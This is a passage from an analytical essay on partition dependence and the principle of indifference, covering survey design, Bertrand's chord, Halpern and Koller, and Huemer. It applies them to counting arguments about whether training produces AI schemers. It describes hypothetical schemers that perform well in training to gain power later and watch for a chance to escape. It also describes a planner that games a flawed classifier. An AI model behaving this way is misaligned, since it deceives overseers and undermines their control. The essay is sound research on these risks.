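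The judge in the running example puts the total probability of misalignment at 0.32. Given that the system is misaligned, the support for the four kinds is 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but the judge leans toward 25 percent for each and says 34, 28, 22 and 16 percent. Multiplying these by 0.32 gives 0.109, 0.090, 0.070 and 0.051. They add up to 0.32 because the percentages add up to 100, so dividing schemers into more kinds would not change the total.

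However, the total is still 12 points above the support, because the yes/no question itself biases the answer upward and the method keeps whatever total the first question produced. The parts are distorted too, with "any other unwanted goal" getting 0.051, two and a half times its support. The analyst also still has to choose what to ask first, and that choice affects the result. If the first question is whether the system is a schemer, the judge gives 0.224, about three times the 0.070 that schemers get when the analyst starts with "misaligned". Anyone publishing a figure for scheming should therefore state which question came first.

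### An experiment on lists of AI goals

The most direct way to measure the effect is to give different lists to different people. Each person answers once, so there is no earlier answer to remember, and random assignment means that the groups start with similar beliefs on average. Four groups would be enough to separate the pull of the list from the information in it:

| List | Misaligned share of cells | Predicted total if λ = 0.15 | Predicted total if λ = 0.4 |
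|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned cell, nine aligned kinds | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Misaligned or aligned | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Nine misaligned kinds, one aligned cell | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Nine misaligned cells split by training date, one aligned cell | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictions assume a support of 0.2 and the linear formula. All groups would read the same definition of "misaligned", including its threshold, before seeing their list. The researcher would then plot each group's mean total against the misaligned share of its cells and fit a line. The slope estimates λ and the intercept estimates (1 − λ) × S, so the researcher could then solve for S.

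The list split by training date is a control. It has as many cells as the list of nine kinds but gives no information about how AI systems go wrong. If both groups report equally high totals, the tendency toward equal shares is enough to explain them. If only the list of kinds raises the total, people are responding to what it describes, perhaps because it reminds them of possibilities they had neglected. Some respondents will find a split by date so odd that they guess its purpose, which would make the tendency look weaker than it is on ordinary lists.

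Describing all nine kinds to everyone beforehand would give every group the same information, but people about to answer the yes/no question would then have the long list in mind, as may have happened with the IBM question in the 2025 replication. A researcher with enough participants could give the descriptions to half of each group and compare the halves.

Answers to the extinction questions had standard deviations of 22 to 26 points. The sample sizes below assume a similar spread and the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent level. Comparing the yes/no question with the list of nine kinds needs about 230 people per group if λ is 0.15, but more than 3,000 if λ is 0.04, as the IBM question implied. Comparing the two extreme lists needs only about 60 per group at λ = 0.15. Groups of 655, the size of the smallest extinction group in 2023, could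 detect a λ of about 0.09 by comparing the yes/no question with the list of nine kinds.

Researchers should report medians and the share of people who gave exactly equal shares, as well as means. In the 2023 survey, the means for extinction and "extremely bad" differed by 7 points while the medians were the same. If a few respondents adopt equal shares and the rest ignore the list, a single λ describes neither group, and a correction based on it is valid only for the average. For example, with a measured λ of 0.15, a mean of 25 percent on the yes/no question corrects to (0.25 − 0.075)/0.85, or about 21 percent. The same correction applied to one respondent's 5 percent would give a negative probability.

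## The principle of indifference and its dependence on the list

Correcting a survey answer for the pull toward equal shares makes sense only if the pull is an error. Someone who follows the principle of indifference thinks that equal shares are correct whenever no evidence favours any possibility, so this person sets λ to 1 in the linear formula on purpose. The answer can still change with the list, as in the example of Jan's politics.

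### Where equal shares seem right

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, follows Ian Hacking in tracing the principle of indifference to a 1678 memorandum in which Leibniz held that equally possible cases have the same probability. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli applied this idea to the six planets then known, whose orbits all lie within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator. An orbit could tilt by up to 90 degrees, so Bernoulli gave each planet a 1/12 chance of lying that close. Multiplying the six chances gave about 3 in 10 million, and he concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance. Laplace later defined probability as the share of favourable cases among equally possible ones, and Keynes named the principle in 1921.

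Equal probabilities are easy to justify for dice because they rest on physical facts. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, so each face has a probability of 1/6. Anyone can check these probabilities by rolling a die many times.

Suppose the police know that exactly one of 1,000 passengers on a ship stole a necklace, and know nothing else about any of them. A credence of 1/1,000 in each passenger's guilt seems right, even though nobody chose the thief at random. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer 2009) explains why this looks almost true by definition. Suppose a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. If the police had unequal amounts of reason to suspect two passengers, they would have more reason to suspect one than the other. They have no reason to favor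 either, so the amounts must be equal. The argument assumes that reasons come in amounts that can always be compared, and some critics reject that assumption.

Williamson (2018) argues on practical grounds that following the principle minimises the worst-case expected loss. If the police give one passenger a credence above 1/1,000, somebody else gets less, and the police do worst if that person is the thief. But this argument requires a list of possibilities to be chosen first. Suppose the passengers sleep in 400 cabins, and the police's loss depends on how badly they misjudge which cabin the thief sleeps in. They should then spread their credence equally over cabins, which gives a passenger who sleeps alone 1/400.

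### One object, several answers

Suppose a sealed box holds an object and nobody has any information about its colour. If the list is "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. If the list is "red", "blue", "green" and "none of these", with each object fitting exactly one description, the principle gives red 1/4, and "not red" rises from 1/2 to 3/4 because it now covers three of the four descriptions. Both lists are partitions and the evidence is the same, so anyone who applies the principle to both lists contradicts themselves.

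Sometimes one list is clearly the sensible one. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in their pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs should be 1/52. Someone could instead divide the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "something else", then divide the fours into "a club" and "not a club", and get 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first answer is clearly better because a deck already comes divided into 52 cards. There is no such fixed number of colours, or of goals an AI system might have.

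Always using the most detailed list doesn't settle the matter for continuous quantities, as van Fraassen's cube factory example shows. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm?

| Quantity given equal shares | Possible range | Range for edges under 1 cm | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
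| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The answers differ because equal increases in length do not produce equal increases in volume. Increasing the edge from 0 to 1 cm adds 1 cm³, while increasing it from 1 to 2 cm adds 7 cm³. Someone who spreads credence evenly over length therefore puts half of it on volumes between 0 and 1 cm³ and half on volumes between 1 and 8 cm³. In the case of the red object, a defender of the principle could object that "not red" lumps several colours together. That objection does not apply here, because every length corresponds to exactly one volume, so neither description is more detailed than the other.

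### Bertrand's chord

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in the late 1880s. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand drew an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and asked for the probability that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side. The side lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. Three ways of applying equal shares give three answers:

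| What gets equal shares | When the chord is longer than the side | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is under half the radius | 1/2 |
| The position of one end around the circle, given the other end | It falls in the middle third of the circumference, measured from the other end | 1/3 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | It falls in a central circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

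*The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that this is a paradox only for someone who expects the principle to give a unique answer. On its reading, the principle requires only that the probabilities stay the same when the circle is rotated. All three answers meet that requirement, and so does every other number from 0 to 1. This reading removes the contradiction but leaves Bertrand's question unanswered.

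### Why no rule avoids the problem entirely

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask whether some other rule could do better. They begin with a person who has no information about whether an object is colourful. They first examine maximum entropy, which selects the most even probabilities that fit the available information. With no information, it gives equal probability to every state a language can describe. If the language has only the word "colourful", there are two states, and the probability that the object is colourful is 1/2. If it has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means at least one of these, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each word can be true or false. The object is colourful in all but one of them, so the probability is 7/8.

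Halpern and Koller then formally define a change of representation as an embedding, a function f that maps every event S in one set of states to an event f(S) in another. It must preserve "or" and "not", so that f(S or T) is f(S) or f(T), and f(not S) is not f(S). An embedding is faithful if S implies T exactly when f(S) implies f(T). Translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful, but translating two unrelated statements into the same statement is not, because it adds the information that they are equivalent.

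An inference procedure starts from a knowledge base, which is a set of constraints on probabilities. It selects some of the probability distributions that satisfy the constraints and concludes whatever holds in all of them. Maximum entropy selects the most even distribution. Logical entailment selects every distribution that satisfies the constraints, so it yields only the conclusions that the constraints guarantee. A procedure is representation independent if its conclusions still follow after translation under every faithful embedding.

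Their main results also use two technical terms. A knowledge base is objective if it consists only of the claim that some event has probability 1, as in "the object certainly fits one of these four descriptions". A procedure is essentially entailment if it lets us infer that a probability lies strictly between α and β only when the knowledge base guarantees that the probability is at least α and at most β. The results concern families of procedures, with one procedure for each set of states in a collection. The collection must contain sets of every finite size, and for any two of its sets, it must also contain the set of all pairs that take one state from each.

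| If the procedures are | and | then |
|---|---|---|
| Representation independent | The knowledge base is objective and the procedure applies to it | They are essentially entailment for that knowledge base |
| Robust: conclusions about one set of states do not change when someone adds a constraint that links it to another set without restricting the first | They accept every constraint "α ≤ probability of S ≤ β"; they still accept a constraint when a second set of states joins the first; and they accept any two acceptable constraints together | They are essentially entailment for every knowledge base they accept |
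| Independent by default: told only about one subject, they treat it as statistically independent of any other | They accept every constraint "α ≤ probability of S ≤ β" | They are not representation independent |

The result for objective knowledge bases implies that someone who knows only that a list is complete can conclude almost nothing that survives every change of list. They can say only that an event has probability 1 if the list makes it certain, 0 if the list rules it out, and something in between otherwise. Halpern and Koller illustrate why with the colours. Suppose a procedure gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 when it has no information. "Colourful" could be translated as "red", so red must also get 1/2, and so must blue and green. But "colourful" could also be translated as "red, blue or green", which must then get 1/2 as well, even though the three separate probabilities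 add up to 3/2 if the colours exclude one another.

The result applies only to objective knowledge bases. Halpern and Koller first claimed it for all knowledge bases, but Manfred Jaeger showed that this was wrong. When the knowledge base itself contains probabilities between 0 and 1, a procedure can be representation independent and still go beyond entailment. Halpern and Koller's example is contrived, though. Given that a probability is at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that it is at least 1/3. For a person who updates a prior on evidence, the list matters when choosing the prior, but the wording of the evidence makes no difference.

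Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information and that some dependence on it is unavoidable. They suggest requiring the same answer only under reasonable changes of language, such as from "colourful" to "red, blue or green", and not under a change that turns "red" into "sparrow". Equal shares give the same answer when every cell splits into the same number of parts. The earlier split of one kind of schemer by date raised the equal-share total for "misaligned" because it left the other nine cells whole. Splitting all ten kinds of system into 31 cells each would give 310 cells, 279 of them misaligned, and the total would stay at 0.9.

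### Looking for the symmetries of the problem

Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two ways to resolve the chord paradox. One is to distinguish several problems that Bertrand's wording runs together, and the other is to show that the problem has a single correct answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second approach.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, treats the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so Jaynes reasons that if the question has a definite answer, it can't depend on either. Requiring the same probabilities for a smaller circle with the same centre rules out 1/3, because chords whose ends are spread evenly around one circle do not have ends spread evenly around a smaller one. The remaining answers are (1/2)^q, where q can be any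 positive number. Requiring the same probabilities for a circle moved slightly to one side forces q to be 1, which rules out 1/4 and leaves 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a circle 5 inches across. The lengths of the 128 resulting chords closely matched the prediction. Jaynes had argued that only a very skilled thrower could produce a different pattern, since that pattern would have to change from one circle to the next.

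The experiment supports 1/2 for tossed straws, but not for chords in general. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that Jaynes's method, like the principle of indifference, depends on how the chords are selected. If two spins of a pointer choose two points on the rim, the right answer is 1/3.

Van Fraassen considers a version of the method that seems to give consistent answers for the cube factory. Lengths and volumes are positive and their units are arbitrary, so the probabilities shouldn't change if the factory switches from centimetres to inches. This requires giving each interval a probability proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its upper end to its lower end. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is under 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. In terms of area, the faces are between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability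 that a face is under 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is also 0.63. The answers match because squaring a length doubles its logarithm, which doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction. The method works only if the range excludes zero, because the logarithm diverges there.

The logarithmic method fails for a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, because it gives conflicting answers. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the water's share of the total gives a 0.27 probability that at least 5 cc is water, while spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water gives 0.50. Jaynes conceded that this problem may be overdetermined, meaning that it has too many symmetries for any probabilities to satisfy them all.

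Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, shows how this can happen with a single unknown number x between 0 and 1. Someone could also describe the unknown by 1 − x, or by the number y for which (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² = 1. Each redescription reverses the order of the numbers, and applying it twice leads back to x, so the old and new descriptions are symmetrical. Someone who knows nothing about x should therefore assign the same probabilities under each description. The 1 − x description turns 0.2 into 0.8, so the chance that x is below 0.2 must equal the chance that it is above 0.8. The circular description turns 0.2 into 0.4, so the same chance must also equal the chance that x is above 0.4. The probability that x is between 0.4 and 0.8 must then be 0. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 gives every other part of the range a probability of 0, so the total probability comes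 to 0 instead of 1.

Jaynes's method therefore singles out a correct partition only when a problem has enough symmetries to determine the answer but not so many that they conflict. Someone must also judge which redescriptions leave the problem unchanged. For a finite list of n cells, the obvious symmetry is that the cells can be relabeled in any order, which again gives each cell a probability of 1/n, whatever the list.

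### Possibilities that explain the others

Huemer proposes a restriction called the Explanatory Priority Proviso, under which people should give equal shares only to the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation, meaning those that cause or otherwise account for the rest. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. An equal split between "on" and "off" gives red a probability of 1/2, while an equal split among the colours gives it 1/3. The draw determines the state of the lamp, so under the proviso the answer is 1/3.

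The proviso also handles a continuous case. Sue drives 100 miles, and the trip takes between 1 and 2 hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Spreading probability evenly over time gives a 1/2 chance that the trip takes under 1.5 hours. Spreading it evenly over speed gives 2/3, because such a trip requires an average speed above 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, speed explains how long the trip takes.

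Unlike Jaynes's method, Huemer's gives a reason for preferring a particular list. What happens at the basic level, he argues, settles everything above it, and in the case of the lamp this is convincing. *Against Self-Location* (2024) criticizes a related principle, about a person's uncertainty over which observer they are, on the grounds that specifying a partition is no virtue without a reason to think the partition is right.

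This approach requires people to know what explains what. In the cube factory, the basic quantity might be length if a machine cuts the cubes to size, or volume if workers pour measured amounts of iron into moulds. The problem doesn't specify which. Huemer acknowledges that people often don't know the basic level, and suggests that they use the most basic one they know of and revise their credences if they discover a deeper one. Two people with the same evidence about an event can then give different answers because one knows of a deeper level. Huemer also allows that sometimes neither description is more basic, and that the probability may then be indeterminate.

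Even at the basic level, someone has to list the possibilities. Suppose an unfamiliar process produces either A or B each time. Huemer's first proposal is to spread credence evenly over the chance of A, from 0 to 1, because that chance explains the individual results. After 98 As in a row, the probability that the next result is A is then 99 percent. The proposal assumes that laws of nature govern events. If laws only summarise what happens, the basic possibilities are the sequences of results, and spreading credence evenly over those keeps the probability at 50 percent however many As have come before.

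Under that first proposal, no number of results could confirm a law that the process always produces A, because an exact chance of 1 starts with zero probability. Huemer therefore considers giving half the credence to strict laws and half to laws of chance. A single A then raises the probability of another A to 83 percent, which Huemer finds hard to believe. One suggested remedy is to add a third option, that no law governs the process and A has a chance of 1/2 each time. With a third of the credence on each option, that probability falls from 83 to 72 percent. Adding an option to the list has again changed the answer, this time at the level that was supposed to be basic.

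### Blaming the judgments of symmetry

The philosopher Roger White defends the principle differently in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*. White argues that the contradictions come from mistaken judgments about evidence, and that people would run into them even without assigning equal credences. Suppose a factory makes square plates with sides of up to 2 feet. The evidence seems to favour neither a side under 1 foot nor a side of 1 to 2 feet. It also seems to favour neither an area under 1 square foot nor an area of 1 to 2 square feet. But a side under 1 foot is the same as an area under 1 square foot, and a side of 1 to 2 feet is the same as an area of 1 to 4 square feet. The evidence would therefore support an area of 1 to 2 square feet exactly as strongly as an area of 1 to 4. That is absurd, because the wider range includes the narrower one along with other areas that nobody has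 ruled out.

No step in this argument mentions credences. If it works, at least one of the judgments that the evidence is balanced must be false, and a person who applies the principle only when the evidence really is balanced will never contradict themselves. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence fails. One way to resist the defence is to deny that balance carries over from one pair of possibilities to the next. A person who can't say whether a painter or a composer was the greater artist may still be unable to say after learning that the composer wrote one more fine song, so having no preference is not the same as judging the two exactly equal. If evidence works like this, White's chain of comparisons fails. The principle also loses its justification, because two possibilities may not deserve equal credence even when the evidence favours neither.

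White's defence implies that the evidence can't be balanced over both lengths and areas in the way people assume, but it doesn't show which judgment is wrong, and both may be. On White's terms, anyone who gives equal credence to each AI goal on a list must first show that the evidence is balanced across that list.

### Giving up the single number

Norton accepts both the principle of indifference and the requirement that ignorance survive redescription. He rejects the further assumption that a state of ignorance must be a probability distribution. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we don't know which. Dividing probability equally gives France 1/3, but merging Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles" raises it to 1/2. Norton instead assigns each country the same degree of belief, written I. The merger doesn't change France's degree,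 and France and the British Isles should have equal degrees, so the British Isles must also have I. The same reasoning assigns I to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible, including "Ireland", "Ireland or Great Britain" and "not France".

This is almost the same argument that Halpern and Koller made with three colours, but it leads to the opposite conclusion. Halpern and Koller keep probabilities and give up full independence from the list, while Norton keeps the independence and gives up additivity. No list is privileged on Norton's view, because all of them give the same answer. But I is not a number, so nobody can multiply it by the harm from an outcome or update it with the usual rules. It also describes only complete ignorance, so someone who has watched a system pass or fail an honesty test needs another way to express how much that evidence matters.

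Another option is to use a set of probability distributions instead of one. Halpern and Koller give the exact condition under which this removes dependence on a particular change of list. A person assigns a set of priors to each set of states, then updates by changing each prior as little as possible to fit the new information. The conclusions stay the same under a faithful change exactly when the two sets of priors correspond, meaning that every prior in one has a counterpart in the other that gives the same probabilities to the same events. No list needs to be privileged if the sets are large enough. But for the conclusions to stay the same under every faithful change, a set must contain all priors that give no uncertain event a probability of 0 or 1, so the credence in "red" covers everything between 0 and 1.

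Inconclusive evidence can't narrow a set of priors this wide. Suppose a witness's report is four times as likely if the object is red as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds of red by 4, which turns a prior of 0.5 into 0.8 and a prior of 0.01 into about 0.04. But the set contains all possible odds, and multiplying them all by 4 yields all possible odds again. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, even after a hundred such reports.

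With a narrower set of priors, evidence can shift the range. If the priors for red run from 0.1 to 0.9, the same report gives posteriors from 0.31 to 0.97. But someone has to choose the limits on the priors, and choose limits for scarlet and crimson if the list later divides red into them. Halpern and Koller's method can keep the range for red the same after that division if whoever sets up the priors has counted the division as a reasonable change.

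## Counting arguments about AI goals

Anyone who assigns equal probability to each possibility on a list has to justify how the list divides the possibilities, as the cube factory and chord examples show. This also applies to counting arguments about AI goals, including the one Carlsmith sets out for expecting schemers. Carlsmith gives a strict version, which depends heavily on the list, and a hazy version, which depends on it less.

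### The strict and the hazy version

Carlsmith sorts the models that would score highly in training into four classes. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A training saint wants gold coins. A misgeneralised model wants something that went along with the coins in training, such as gold objects of any kind. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something that lies beyond the episode, and collects coins because a high score now will help it gain power later. The strict counting argument then runs as follows:

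1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals in order to score highly.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals and still score highly, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue those goals.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score highly than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The reasoning behind the second premise is that a model that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time has the same reason to collect coins today as a model that wants staples or happiness. A non-schemer's goal has to lead to the coins directly, and few goals do. Non-schemers in this argument can be misaligned, so a low credence in schemers is compatible with a high credence in misalignment.

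Counting arguments are weakest where they infer that a class of models is probable because it contains more models. Carlsmith, who gives the detailed version of the argument, says it isn't clear how to make sense of this inference. It would hold if stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that trains neural networks through a long series of small adjustments, were equally likely to produce any model that scores highly. It would also hold for someone who has no idea which models SGD favours and so assigns each the same probability. But SGD may favour one class over another, and then the number of models in each class is weak evidence about the outcome.

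Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score highly, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So unless someone has a strong account of why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Carlsmith calls this version "unprincipled and informal", but it still depends on the number of goals that could lead to scheming. A model could also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility much less weight because only one odd goal leads to it. Roughly this kind of argument accounts for much of Carlsmith's credence of about 25 percent in scheming.

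Carlsmith also acknowledges that the possibility of schemers may feel weighty to him partly because people who work on AI safety talk about them a great deal. This effect would be related to the pruning bias in the fault-tree experiments.

### What equal shares would imply

If a list has one aligned goal and k misaligned ones, and each goal gets equal credence, the credence in misalignment is k/(k + 1). That is 0.5 for one misaligned goal, 0.9 for nine, and 0.99 for 99.

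Splitting the aligned goal reverses the effect, so the credence in misalignment returns to 0.5 with 99 goals of each kind and falls to 0.1 with 99 misaligned goals and 891 aligned ones. The extra aligned goals are easy to find, since developers might be content with a model that values speed a little more than thoroughness, or the reverse, or with one that resolves conflicting instructions in any of several sensible ways. A defender of the count could object that these are only variants of one goal, but to a person who loses control of the world to an AI pursuing paperclips or staples, those are variants of one goal too. The defender needs a reason to treat one kind of difference as making a new goal and the other as not.

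Carlsmith notes that the space of goals looks infinite, so "counting" goals has to mean using a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of goals. (A network on a real computer has finitely many possible parameter settings, which could literally be counted.) If there are infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones, the misaligned share can depend entirely on the order in which the goals are listed. One list might repeat a pattern of nine misaligned goals and one aligned goal, while another repeats nine aligned goals and one misaligned goal. Both lists can eventually include every goal, but the misaligned share approaches 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second.

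For schemers in particular, equal shares give these answers:

| What gets equal shares | Credence in "schemer" |
|---|---|
| Schemer or non-schemer | 0.5 |
| Carlsmith's four classes of model | 0.25 |
| The ten kinds of system on the engineer's list, two of them schemers | 0.2 |
| Individual goals, with 1,000 schemer goals for each non-schemer goal | 0.999 |

The second row matches Carlsmith's gut estimate of 25 percent. Carlsmith didn't derive the figure that way, but someone who had the four classes in mind and leaned toward equal shares would be pulled toward that number. They would also have trouble telling by introspection whether this had happened.

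Even a very lopsided count may matter less than it seems. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build working cars. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, a ratio of about 10^30 to one. If each training step can cut the space of goals in half, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio. Carlsmith understands from an informal conversation that training a model with more than a trillion parameters might take over a million steps.

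The 100 steps help only if something in training selects against schemers. Training scores alone won't select against them if schemers and training saints score equally well, but Carlsmith gives two reasons they might not. A schemer has to spend some of its reasoning on strategy and on checking whether it is time to escape, which may lower its score. And before a model understands that it is in training, a long-term goal that leads it to give up reward will lower its score.

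### The parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test the strict argument by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, where the answer is already known. A neural network overfits when it reproduces its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. The parallel argument is that a network must implement a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more networks that overfit, so, other things being equal, SGD should produce one. Before deep learning took off, many researchers expected something like this of any model with more parameters than data points.

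In Belrose and Pope's example, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning an answer to every pair. The network was trained on 992 of the pairs. That leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions with a perfect training score, and nearly all of them give nonsense on the rest. Belrose and Pope report that the fraction of these functions that get more than half of the unseen problems right is too close to zero for standard software to compute. A simple bound puts it below 1 in 10^184,000,000.

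The network learned to handle unseen problems, although the strict argument implies that it should almost certainly have overfitted. Wider networks also usually do better on new examples, whereas the argument implies that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more functions.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so those functions can't be dropped from the list as impossible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples and obtained networks with nearly perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new data. These bad networks often lie close to the good ones in parameter space, but ordinary SGD still ends up at the good ones.

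This is strong evidence against equal shares over functions. It doesn't settle whether counting goals works any better, or how much it weakens the hazy version. Belrose and Pope say the hazy version fails too, because the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, as there are "lots of ways" to overfit. In reply, the writer Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict argument is very weak but thought the hazy one was still weak evidence.

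Barnett also rejected the essay's conclusion, which puts the credence in spontaneous scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Barnett seems right, because when an argument for a claim fails, people should return to the credence they had without it, and a credence of 0.1 percent needs its own support. Belrose and Pope do offer some support, saying that deep networks act like collections of shallower networks, in which the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires would be hard to implement. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. The point about chains of reasoning carries less weight now that models routinely reason through long sequences of written steps. Both points are claims about inductive bias, the tendency of training to produce some models over others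 that score equally well, and their relevance does not depend on the counting argument.

### Whether goals are more basic than behaviour

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference. Their objection is partition dependence, though they don't use that term. They add an example to the usual paradoxes, a falling die that can rotate around three axes. Assigning equal probability to every final orientation would imply that dice usually come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner.

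They see one possible defence of the counting argument. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, Huemer's proviso might allow equal credences across goals but not across functions. The parallel with overfitting would then fail, so it would not refute the argument about schemers.

Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this way "goal realism". On that view, a model has something like a slot that holds its goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They prefer "goal reductionism". On this view, a model learns many habits of response to particular situations, and talk of its goal is a convenient summary of them.

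Belrose and Pope argue partly from efficiency. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the task at hand, and networks trained as a whole for one task generally beat networks assembled from reusable modules. They also describe a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible surgical plans, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system's goal appears to be avoiding lawsuits, but as the number of plans grows, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate, rather than to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. Knowing what the inner score measures would therefore be a poor way to predict what the system does.

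Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Natural selection produced frogs that snap at flies, but we could equally say it produced frogs that snap at small black dots, because the dots in a frog's environment are usually flies. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise fact about whether the frog is after flies or dots. By analogy, there would be no hidden fact about whether the model with the gold coins wants coins or gold objects. That may be so while the model sees only gold coins, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions once it sees a gold ring, and alignment researchers worry mainly about situations that training didn't cover.

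Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope defends a modest form of goal realism. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that the flight will get them there, so the goal helps to explain the behaviour. If AIs become as goal-directed as a person planning a trip, their goals will explain their behaviour too. Carlsmith grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in some thinner sense. Belrose described the section on goal realism as an argument in the alternative, meaning that if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever goals are.

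But even if Carlsmith were right about New York, goal realism wouldn't justify dividing credence equally among goals. Under Huemer's proviso, credence should be divided equally at the most basic level known, and goals aren't at that level. The training data, the reward, the random starting parameters and the update rule together determine which goal a model ends up with, just as the draw of a marble determined whether the lamp was on. Someone who follows the proviso should spread credence over those causes, and would then have to work out which goals they lead to.

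### Restaurants, suspects and detectives

Carlsmith's reply also defends the hazy argument directly, using an example. Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant, and we know only that he went to a restaurant on Saturday. Carlsmith thinks the probability that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant should be "hefty", and that it would be odd to be confident that he went somewhere else.

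Equal shares over restaurants give Chinese food a probability of 1,000/1,101, or 0.91, while equal shares over cuisines give it 1/3. Carlsmith had used a similar case in the original report to make nearly the opposite point. If Bob may strongly prefer one cuisine and we don't know which, it is tempting to spread credence over cuisines, though the number of restaurants still has some relevance, for instance because more restaurants mean more variety in quality within a cuisine. A footnote to the reply concedes that such cases can get complicated, and that "hefty" is the wrong answer on some ways of dividing up the possibilities.

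The number of restaurants is evidence about what diners choose, even without appealing to indifference, because restaurants without customers close. A city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants is therefore one where many people eat Chinese food, and Bob is probably a typical resident. No similar process removes goals from a list of possible goals, so a goal that no training process would ever produce counts as much as any other.

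Carlsmith adds an analogue of overfitting. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, though counting would have suggested the cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about where Bob ate much, and so doesn't think the absence of overfitting should change our view of scheming much. The evidence would matter more if Bob had gone out of his way to eat Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants. So a critic has to name a property that SGD favours and show that non-schemers have it and schemers don't. "Behaves the same way on new inputs" doesn't obviously qualify, since a schemer pursues one goal throughout. Simplicity is a leading candidate, but some people argue that it favours schemers.

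This reply works well against the claim that overfitting settles the matter, but less well as a defence of "hefty". If counting has given a badly wrong answer about golf and a wildly wrong one about four-digit addition, it is sensible to trust it less the next time, even without knowing why it failed.

Carlsmith's other case resembles the stolen necklace on the ship. One of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer, and it seems reasonable to have a credence of about 1/1,000 that one resident, Mortimer P. Snodgrass, is guilty. Carlsmith asks why credence should be spread over the residents in this case but not over possible AI goals. The challenge is fair because, as one commenter pointed out, counting works well enough in ordinary life, for instance in predicting that any particular pupil is unlikely to be the first person you meet at school.

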